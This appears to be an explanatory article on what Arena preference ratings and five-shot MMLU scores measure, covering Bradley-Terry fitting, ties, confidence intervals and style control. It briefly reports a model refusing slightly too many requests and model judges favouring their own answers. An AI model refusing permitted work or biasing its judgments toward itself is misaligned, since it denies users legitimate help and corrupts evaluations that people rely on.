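# What human preference arenas and few-shot MMLU scores measure in language models

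## Two ways of scoring a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the program again, repeating this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Hundreds now exist, and people need a way to compare them when choosing one or judging whether this year's are better than last year's.

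Two numbers have long served that purpose. One is a rating from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they like better. The other is the percentage of questions a model gets right on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

### Size and training

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers in the program. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts them little by little until the program predicts the text in an enormous collection of documents about as well as it can. A model's size is the number of parameters it has, and its name often includes that number. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Granite 4.2 3B has 3 billion. Some names include two numbers, such as Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has 26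 billion parameters in all and uses about 4 billion of them for any one word.

Bigger models need more memory and cost more to run, so it matters whether a small one is as good. Anyone can look up the size of an open-weight model, since its developer lets the public download the parameters. The companies behind most leading closed models, including Claude and Gemini, do not disclose their models' sizes.

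Training on documents alone produces a base model, which is awkward to talk to. If asked "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with four more quiz questions, because quiz questions often follow one another in the documents. So developers usually train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and often on people's judgments of which response is better. The resulting instruction-tuned model has the same number of parameters, or very nearly, but behaves quite differently.

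The first arena ranking shows how much the second stage matters. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) rated nine models, including LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, and two models that other groups had made by training it further. LLaMA scored 932 points. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had tuned on demonstrations of how to follow instructions, scored 1,008, and Vicuna, tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared, scored 1,169. The 237-point gap between LLaMA and Vicuna means that Vicuna should win about four out of five votes that name a winner when the two are compared. The ratings rested on only 4,700 votes, so the exact figures are rough, but size cannot explain the differences because all three models have 13 billion parameters.

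### A battle and a test question

Suppose a visitor to Arena types, "Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the heating." The site sends the request to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor can keep chatting with both models if neither seems better yet, and then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site draws new models for the next request. Each such comparison is a battle, and a vote for one of the two answers is a decisive vote.

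Much of the design protects the models' anonymity. Votes cast after seeing the models' names do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a further filter that removes conversations mentioning a model or its maker, since these could reveal which model is answering. Visitors choose what to ask, without suggestions from the site, and decide for themselves what "better" means. The researchers saw no hope of holding thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

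Voters often decline to pick a winner. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 battles from April to July 2025. The answer labelled A won 35.8 percent of them and the answer labelled B won 36.7 percent. The other 27.5 percent were ties or pairs that the voter thought were both bad. Arena has since added another source of votes by turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. These votes have counted since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

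MMLU has no voters. Here is a made-up question in its style, of the kind a first-year economics student might meet:

> A bank lends a bakery money for one year at a fixed interest rate of 4 percent. Over the year prices rise by 7 percent, which neither side expected. Who gains from the surprise?
>
> A. The bank, because its interest income rises with prices
> B. The bakery, because it repays with money that buys less
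> C. Both, because the loan is worth more at the end of the year
> D. Neither, because the contract fixes the interest rate

If the answer to an MMLU question is B, a model gets the mark only for picking B. Blind guessing scores about 25 percent over the whole exam. The usual version puts five solved questions before each new one (hence "five-shot", or more loosely "few-shot"), so that even a base model has a pattern to continue. A program marks every model's answers in the same way.

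### Where the two measures came from

MMLU is the older of the two. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because existing tests kept becoming too easy for models. The best models beat people at GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and at its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. Meanwhile, developers were training models on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any test covered the specialised material in them. So students collected questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use in admissions. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. According to the paper, the test has 14,079 questions, but the version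 people run has 14,042, of which 13,937 are distinct by the count in Stanford AIMS's *MMLU*.

The exam was hard at the time. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8 percent, and people have treated that figure as the human score to beat ever since. It is less certain than it looks, because they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where an exam board had published one and made an educated guess where none had. They also tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters did no better than guessing. The version with 175 billion got 43.9 percent, but its scores varied widely by subject, with 69 percent on US foreign policy and 26 percent on college chemistry.

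They also considered having models write free answers, but decided against it because nobody had an agreed way to mark them. Two and a half years later, the same difficulty led to the arena. After ChatGPT appeared, research groups were releasing new chatbots every week. Zheng and colleagues belonged to LMSYS, a research group that started at the University of California, Berkeley, and had also made Vicuna. They observed that chatbots are meant to handle open-ended requests, and that it is very hard to write a program that judges the quality of the answers, so they asked people to judge them. They opened the site to the public in late April 2023 and published the first ranking about a week later.

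Chiang and colleagues sort tests of language models by whether their questions are fixed and how answers are judged, and MMLU and the arena differ on both. MMLU has fixed questions with known answers, while the arena takes fresh questions and judges answers only by what people prefer. A fixed exam is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it to check the results. But its questions can end up in the text used to train later models, and many useful requests, like the email to the landlord, have no single right answer. Fresh requests from the public avoid both problems, but the scores then depend on opinions that vary from one visitor to the next.

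### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two terms from educational testing, help in judging these scores. Reliability is how little a score changes when someone repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions. Validity is how well a score supports a claim based on it.

It makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what it is valid for. If a man steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 80 kilograms each time, the scale is reliable. If it is also properly adjusted, the readings are good evidence that he weighs 80 kilograms, but poor evidence that he is fit.

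Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, estimates that rewording the prompt changes an MMLU score by around 4 to 5 percent, even though the questions themselves never change. That is more than the gap between many competing models. An arena rating depends on who happened to visit, what they asked and which models the site happened to select. Collecting more votes averages out most of this luck, but it doesn't correct a lasting skew in the audience. If programmers visit far more often than nurses, extra votes give a more precise estimate of what an audience full of programmers prefers. Whether that is a defect depends on the claim the rating is used to support.

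### Where they stand in late 2026

The arena is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. It moved from the LMSYS site to its own in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), raised $100 million from investors in 2025, and dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected over 82 million votes.

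Arena also has separate leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images and video. In June 2026, it added one for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. Unlike the original leaderboard, this one uses both votes and users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file or ask for another try.

The text leaderboard descends directly from the 2023 ranking. On November 22, 2026, it covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). All nine of the original models are still listed. Vicuna 13B, the first winner, ranks 393rd, and the other eight rank 415th or lower. Only 34 points separate the first model from the fifteenth, so the leader should win about 55 of every 100 decisive votes between them.

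MMLU has the opposite problem, because it has little left to measure among the top models. Stanford HAI found that leading models now match or exceed the human baseline. Popular tests usually reach what researchers call saturation, where the best models all score near the maximum and the remaining differences are too small to tell from noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each of 60 language model tests with the gap that chance alone could produce, and rated 29 of the tests as highly saturated. The paper also points out that saturation can be good news. If a test measures what it should, models that cluster near the top have mastered the task, though a buyer choosing among them still needs another test.

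Several harder exams now supplement or replace MMLU. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, and it separates models better. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models, were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Stanford HAI reported, however, that by early 2026 fifteen models had passed 87 percent on MMLU-Pro, with the best at about 91. GPQA, which asks doctoral-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be hard for AI, are harder still, but scores on both have been rising fast.

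### What people conclude from the numbers

People most often conclude that the model with the higher score is more capable. Stanford HAI uses arena ratings this way to judge which companies and countries are ahead. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which the institute also expresses as a lead of 2.7 percent. The percentage means very little, because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary and only differences in points are informative. Inferring capability from votes requires assuming that people tend to prefer the more capable model's answers, but according to the same survey, what people prefer can differ from what is correct. Inferring capability from an MMLU score requires assuming that models that are better at answering exam questions also tend to be better at other kinds of work.

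People also conclude that users will like the higher-rated model better. The arena is designed to support this kind of conclusion, since LMArena says its leaderboard exists to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". But the votes come from people who visit Arena and are based on the requests they bring. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients needs to know how well it would serve a different group of people, who may ask different questions. MMLU is even less help to the hospital, because it gives credit for choosing the right option, regardless of whether a reader would find the model's explanation clear or kind.

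Companies have an obvious commercial reason to claim that a small model matches a large one, and leaderboards contain many examples. On Arena's November 2026 list, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, ranks 84th, while OpenAI's GPT-5 in its "High" setting ranks 113th. OpenAI has never published GPT-5's size, so outsiders cannot say how much the two models differ in size. Lower on the list, Gemma 2 2B ranks twenty places above Llama 2 70B, which came out a year earlier and has about thirty times as many parameters.

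When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, they tested both GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters. UnifiedQA scored 48.9 percent, five points more than the largest GPT-3, which had sixteen times as many parameters. But UnifiedQA's developers had trained it specifically on question-and-answer datasets, and GPT-3 had had no such training, so the comparison involved differences in training as much as in size.

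## How votes become a ranking

To rank the models, Arena computes one number for each from a table of battles. Each row lists the two models in a battle and the outcome. The basic calculation does not use the request or the answers, but a variant called style control also uses differences in the answers' length and formatting.

Counting wins alone would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), Zermelo published it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry, for whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952.

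### Fitting the strengths

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, and e is about 2.718. If the strengths are equal, each side wins half the time. If A's strength is 1 higher, A wins 73 percent of the time.

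The strengths can't be observed directly, so a program finds the values that best fit the votes. It uses logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each battle, the program calculates how probable the actual result was under its current estimates of the strengths. The penalty for that battle is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0.11 for a win rated 90 percent likely and 2.30 for a win rated 10 percent likely. The program adjusts all the strengths together until the total penalty is as small as possible.

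Suppose three models have met 100 times in each pairing, with these results:

| Pairing | Actual wins for the first model | Wins predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 57 |
| B against C | 60 | 57 |
| A against C | 60 | 63 |

No three strengths can reproduce all of these results, so the fit is slightly off on each one. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, under the formula A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69 times in 100. These voters preferred A to C only 60 times. The best-fitting strengths put A 0.27 above B, and B 0.27 above C.

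The fit's predictions for A still add up to the 120 battles it won (57 + 63 = 120). In every Bradley–Terry fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, even when the predictions for particular opponents are off.

### From strengths to ratings

Strengths like 0.27 are awkward to read, so the arena converts them to the scale that chess players use:

> rating = (400 / ln 10) × strength + constant

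The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so one unit of strength is worth about 174 points, and the gap of 0.27 becomes 47 points. In terms of ratings, the formula for a win is

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 400-point gap therefore means the favourite has ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point gap gives it a 64 percent chance, a 50-point gap 57 percent, and a 10-point gap 51.4 percent.

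*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) calls the conversion from strengths to ratings "purely cosmetic" and describes it as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which gives the same scale if the strengths are in base-10 logarithms. The scale's zero is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, in a demonstration in the announcement of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software behind the leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1,124 points. On Arena's public leaderboard of November 2026, Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that ranks far below Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 1,305.

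The newest ratings come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena's leaderboards. For November 23 to 29, 2026, the text leaderboard included these models:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Confidence interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,517 to 1,537 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,515 to 1,525 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,504 to 1,520 | 5,611 |
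| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 1,506 to 1,518 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 18,959 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 1,497 to 1,505 | 64,030 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, leads the tenth-place model by 26 points. Dividing 26 by 400 gives 0.065, and ten to the power 0.065 is 1.16. The odds are therefore 1.16 to 1 in its favor, which means it is expected to win about 54 percent of votes between the two. Against the second-place model, 7 points behind, it is expected to win 51 percent. Scores at the top were just as close in early September, when first place had 1,507 points and twelfth had 1,489. That 18-point gap corresponds to an expected 53 percent for the leader.

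### The difference from chess

People often call arena ratings "Elo ratings", after the chess system that Arpad Elo devised. Both systems use the same formula for the chance of a win but calculate the ratings differently. Elo's system goes through the games in order and updates both players' ratings after each one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an update that adds K × (1 − E) points to the winner's rating and subtracts the same number from the loser's. E is the winner's chance of winning, as predicted by the ratings before the game, and K is a fixed step size. If K is 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points, and beating someone rated 200 points higher earns about 24.

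Elo updates give recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline. The arena's ranking method assumes that a language model stays the same, so its older battles should count as much as its recent ones. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the battles at once, so their order makes no difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a rating updated after each battle never settles on a fixed value, which is useful if the competitors or voters are changing but a drawback otherwise.

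The arena published Elo scores at first but switched to Bradley–Terry strengths because, Chiang and colleagues explain, they are better for statistical estimation. Tang and colleagues later compared four rating systems by replaying three sets of arena battles in order and predicting each result before revealing it. Elo's accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points below that of the other systems, which included a battle-by-battle version of Bradley–Terry.

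### Correcting for uneven sampling

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule that favours pairs whose results are still uncertain. Under this rule, a pair's chance of selection is proportional to how much one more battle would narrow its confidence interval. If two pairs have equally noisy results, one with 10 battles so far is about thirty times as likely to be selected as one with 100.

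To undo the imbalance, the calculation divides each battle's penalty by the probability that the site chooses that pair. If A and B meet three times as often as A and C, each vote on A and B counts a third as much. The result estimates what the ratings would be if every pair met equally often.

The weights make a systematic difference only when the Bradley–Terry formula describes voters imperfectly, so that different pairings imply different strengths, as in the three-model table above. There, showing A against C far more often than the other pairs would pull the fit towards that one result, and the weights prevent this. They also make the ratings noisier, because a few votes on rare pairs can change them substantially. Weighting cannot help with pairs that never meet, so the relative strength of those models has to be estimated from their results against shared opponents.

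Anyone can try the calculation with Arena-Rank, a free Python package that LMArena released along with a set of real votes. The package replaced older public code that the company had stopped maintaining. It includes reweighting for models with few battles and runs more than 30 times faster than the old code.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

A different set of 4,255 votes would give Gemini 4 Carbon a slightly different rating, and the confidence interval indicates how different it might be. The older code estimated the interval with the bootstrap. It drew battles at random from the table, allowing repeats, until it had a new table of the same size, and then fitted the ratings again. It repeated this many times to see how much the ratings varied.

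Arena-Rank instead calculates the interval directly with a formula. Chiang and colleagues had recommended one such formula, the sandwich estimator, because it gave narrower intervals than the bootstrap in simulations with many votes. It also remains valid in large samples when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't accurately describe how people vote.

In Arena-Rank's demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating has a standard error of 3.29 points. Its interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.46 points, on each side, which is the usual 95 percent interval for one model at a time. If the leaderboard uses the same setting for its 427 models, about 21 intervals should miss the rating the model would get from unlimited votes of the same kind.

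More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes about four times as many. Claude Opus 4.6, in seventh place, has 84,109 votes and an interval of ±3, compared with ±10 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Arena has changed how it turns intervals into ranks. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. This rule puts the top four models in joint first place when applied to the November intervals. Arena now gives every model its own rank, in order of rating, and adds a "rank spread" to show the uncertainty. The best rank in the spread follows the 2024 rule, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures give a spread of 1 to 4.

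Arena defines ties generously, counting two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 could rank as high as third, so its spread overlaps with Gemini 4 Carbon's, even though the top of its interval is 4 points below the bottom of the leader's.

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the votes favour one of them. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 15 points above Muse Wonder, and their intervals overlap by one point. If the errors in their ratings are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is the square root of 10² + 6², or about 12 points. The 15-point gap is larger than that, so the votes favour Gemini 4 Carbon, although the old rule would have ranked the two models joint first.

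*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2025) shows that removing very few votes can change which model ranks first. In an older set of arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview ranked first and GPT-4-0125-preview second. Removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, swapped them. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a model it was expected to beat. One voter had asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna 13B. The other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model. Upsets like these affect a rating most because the rating formula assigns them a low probability.

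The two models were versions of the same product with almost equal ratings, and they are still next to each other on the November 2026 leaderboard, in 283rd and 284th place, so the result is alarming mainly for someone who needs to know which model is really first. A larger gap takes more votes to reverse. A rough calculation, which ignores weights and ties, suggests that removing one of Gemini 4 Carbon's typical wins lowers its rating by about 0.08 points, so erasing its 7-point lead would mean removing around 90 wins. Those wins are 2 percent of the model's own votes, but only 0.001 percent of the 9.2 million on the leaderboard. Percentages of all votes can make a ranking look more fragile than it is, since most of the votes concern other models.

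### What a tie means

The Bradley–Terry formula does not include ties. Ameli and colleagues explain that the arena's method counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. The percentages calculated from the ratings therefore count a model's wins plus half its ties as a share of all its votes. If ties are excluded, the favourite's share is a little higher.

Arena also publishes a version of the text leaderboard that leaves out ties. In autumn 2026, the leader had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes with ties and 1,550 points from 3,309 votes without them. Its lead over tenth place was 29 points with ties and 36 without. If ties are about as common in other matches, Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 percent against tenth place becomes about 55 percent when only decisive votes are counted.

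Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if a tie shows that two models are equally good. But a tie may often show only that the request was easy. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, a weak model and a strong one will both answer Lima.

Tang and colleagues tested this idea on about 106,000 arena battles among 55 models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the requests in 3,000 of those battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. A draw was 37 percent more likely than average for the easiest requests and 35 percent more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew. Only the most unequal tenth of pairings drew less often than the rest, by 4 to 11 percent.

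They also replayed the battles without adjusting any ratings after a draw. Predictions usually improved, even though draws still counted among the results to predict. Accuracy rose by a relative 3.0 percent for Elo and 1.1 percent for Bradley–Terry. Omitting the same number of battles at random brought no improvement, so the benefit came specifically from omitting draws. The gains are small, and the difficulty ratings came from a language model whose judgment may differ from a person's. But the finding that draws were not linked to close ratings did not depend on those judgments, and it is hard to reconcile with treating a draw as a sign of equal ability.

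Ties are also a problem for more elaborate formulas. Statisticians have long had versions of Bradley–Terry that predict ties, and the two best known assume that ties become more common as competitors get closer in strength. When Ameli and colleagues applied these models to arena data, the models' tie predictions were off by more than 10 percent. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair cut the error about a hundredfold.

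Easy requests shrink the gaps between models on the leaderboard because they produce more ties. If people prefer model A to model B in 60 percent of decisive votes and there are no ties, A leads by 70 points. If the same two models tie in half of their battles and A still wins 60 percent of the rest, A gets 30 percent from wins and 25 percent from its half of the ties. Its total is then 55 percent, and its lead falls to 35 points.

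### The field of entrants

If every pair of models meets equally often, ranking the models by rating gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. This is because each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and predicted wins rise with rating.

Averaging in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, giving the most points to the first and the fewest to the last, and the candidate with the most total points wins. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences of a mixed group combines them by Borda count, whether or not anyone intended that.

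A known weakness of the Borda count is that a third candidate can change the order of the first two. Imagine that 55 percent of voters rank three models A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are on the site, A wins 55 percent of the votes and leads by 35 points. Then C arrives:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
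| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B now has the highest average, because everybody prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry fit to these results puts B 92 points ahead of A and predicts that B will beat A 63 percent of the time, but A still beats B 55 percent of the time. A has lost first place even though no voter has changed their mind and a majority prefers it to either rival.

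None of this could happen if one strength per model fully described people's preferences, because votes on new models would then just add evidence about the same strengths. In the example, the voters disagree about what makes a good answer, and a single number can't represent that disagreement. Arena voters may well disagree in this way too. A programmer and a novelist could rank the same models differently, each with good reason.

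A high rating means that a model does well on average against the other models on the site. It doesn't guarantee that most people would choose that model over the one ranked just below it. Because the rating depends on which other models are on the site, an unscrupulous developer could try to add entrants that help its own model.

### Why ratings do not transfer between leaderboards

Arena fits each leaderboard separately, so a model can have several ratings, and ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points on the text leaderboard and 1,769 on WebDev, where people vote on websites that the models build. It led the text leaderboard with the lower rating but came fourth on WebDev, 53 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

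Ratings on the text and WebDev leaderboards are not comparable, partly because the constant that sets the level of each list is arbitrary. Shifting every WebDev rating down by the same amount would not make them comparable, because the gaps between ratings depend on how often voters declare a tie and how strongly they agree, and both can vary with the task. First and tenth place were 26 points apart on the text leaderboard and 77 points apart on WebDev. The leaderboards also differ in their entrants, their voters and what those voters look for. IT之家 warns in its weekly report that the leaderboards are independent and unsuitable for comparison with one another.

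Comparing a model's ratings across leaderboards can be misleading. In IT之家's report for early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had its highest rating on the leaderboard where it ranked lowest. It ranked first on the text leaderboard with 1,507 points, third on the one for coding requests with 1,551, and eighth on WebDev with 1,629.

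## What makes people prefer one answer

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but not why. Researchers look for the reasons by measuring properties of both answers, such as accuracy, length and formatting, and checking which ones are associated with winning. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) does this for 128,317 English-language Arena battles among 105 models. The battles date from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025, so they don't include today's leading models.

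### Accuracy and length

For each answer, the researchers recorded thirteen features of its presentation, including length, headers, bold text, tables, links, emoji and tone. To measure accuracy, they had another language model, GLM 5.2, read the request and score the answer from 0 to 10. They told it to ignore style, length and helpfulness.

A score of 10 meant every checkable claim was correct and any code would run. The answer "3" got a 10 for a question about the cube root of 27. An answer about China's college entrance exam got a 5 because it gave the right dates for two years but also a general rule that contradicted them. Another answer got a 0 because it contained a made-up timestamp and a false claim that the model had watched a YouTube video.

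The researchers then fitted a statistical model, related to the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's accuracy, each feature of its presentation and the language model that wrote it separately raise or lower its strength. The weights of these factors vary from user to user.

Accuracy had the largest effect. These are the estimates for a user with average tastes who picks one of two answers that are otherwise alike:

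| First answer | Second answer | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 | Accuracy score of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | Average length | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 | Accuracy score of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | No table | 54% |

Voters clearly penalise an answer that is largely wrong, but they only slightly prefer a perfect answer to one with a minor error. Since 40 percent of answers scored 10 for accuracy and the average was 7.5, many battles were between two mostly correct answers, where accuracy makes less difference.

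Length can make up for a fair number of mistakes. One standard deviation in length is roughly a tripling, judging by the spread in the data. By the same estimates, an answer that scores 6 for accuracy should do about as well as one that scores 10 if it is three times as long.

The 57 percent depends both on how much people value accuracy and on how well they can recognise it, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about accuracy. They often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so even a voter who cares a great deal may miss a minor error. Arena also notes that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect factuality.

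Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16 percent of users give accuracy no weight. This estimate depends on the assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. When they dropped the assumption, the model fitted the votes equally well, and they estimated that 10 percent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fitted better than either. In that version, 35 percent of users give accuracy a weight near zero, 48 percent give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17 percent give it more than five times the average.

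The 16 percent of "users" could be people who never care about accuracy, or ordinary people on occasions when accuracy didn't matter to them. Arena's data link few votes to the same voter, so the researchers treated every battle as if a different person had voted. Accuracy also mattered less for requests where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. For those, an answer scoring 10 for accuracy beat one scoring 7 only about 54 percent of the time.

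### The limits of a model judge

All these results depend on GLM 5.2's scores. To check them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score both answers in 1,400 of the battles, and weighted the results to represent the whole collection. They grouped the scores into low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and the two judges put 81 percent of answers in the same group.

The judges agreed much less about partly correct answers. Of the answers GLM rated partly correct, Opus rated 46 percent the same way, 37 percent higher and 17 percent lower. The judges also disagreed more often when the request or the answer was very long. When both thought one answer in a battle was more accurate, they chose the same one 84 percent of the time.

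Random mistakes in the accuracy scores would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, because some of the answers labelled accurate would not be. A systematic mistake could make it look more important. If GLM 5.2 gave well-presented answers higher accuracy scores than they deserved, some of the apparent effect of accuracy would be due to presentation. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. Fradkin and colleagues found no significant link between the judges' disagreements and length, tables or emoji, which is mildly reassuring, although two language models could share the same bias.

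Model judges also tend to favour their own responses, preferring them 70 percent more often than people do (Arena, 2026). GLM 5.2 came out after all the battles, so it did not score any of its own answers here.

In July 2026, Arena published an accuracy audit of roughly 130,000 text battles. Software extracted the individual claims from each answer and sent search agents to check them on the web. The answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87 percent of all the claims were true. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference. Most of the models that people liked best lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight.

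Accuracy can influence individual votes without separating the models much, which could explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Differences between models accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in Fradkin and colleagues' accuracy scores, and the rest came from differences between answers by the same model. The two measures also treat refusals differently. Arena counts a refusal as perfectly factual because it makes no false claims, but GLM 5.2 was instructed to give a very low score to any answer that failed to address a factual question.

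Visitors can now choose a version of the text leaderboard that gives factuality a weight of 25 percent. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the fact-checking is "very pedantic", and most people would prefer a detailed answer that is 90 percent true to a very short one that is entirely true.

### Tastes that differ from the average

Users disagree a lot about presentation, which average effects don't show. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42 percent of users prefer the same answer without one. Emoji help slightly on average, but 46 percent of users dislike them. Users agree more about length, since only 9 percent prefer shorter answers.

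To see what these differences mean for choosing a model, the researchers collected answers to 4,916 requests from the same ten models and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from their estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average appeal, but for 53 percent of the simulated users, some other model would have been the best single choice.

They then simulated routers, programs that look at all ten answers and pick one to show. A router given only the average user's tastes beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 54 percent of the time. One given each user's own tastes won 65 percent of the time, while picking models with lower benchmark scores on average. No real users voted on these choices, and the result assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one request to the next.

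Changing only how a model writes can also win simulated votes. When researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro what a simulated user liked, its new answers beat its old ones 68 percent of the time. Almost all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, with links alone accounting for 42 percent. Changes in accuracy contributed little. A link raises an answer's score in the statistical model even if the link is broken, and some of the new links may have been broken.

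Luck also affects single battles. The researchers had nine of the models answer 497 requests five times each. The appeal of a model's answers varied slightly more across repeated answers to the same request than the model's advantage varied from request to request. A single battle is therefore weak evidence of which model is better suited to a request, even if the voter judges both answers perfectly.

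### Style control

The arena's operators began adjusting for presentation after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, unexpectedly reached the top of the rankings in 2024 alongside much larger models. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a look through its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

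LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four differences between the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. They are the differences in length, headers, lists and bold text:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))
>
> s = γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. Each z is a difference between the two answers, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The program estimates the strengths and the γs together.

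The differences are relative. For length, the program subtracts B's length from A's and divides by the sum of the two. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore a difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The program then rescales each difference so that the γs are comparable.

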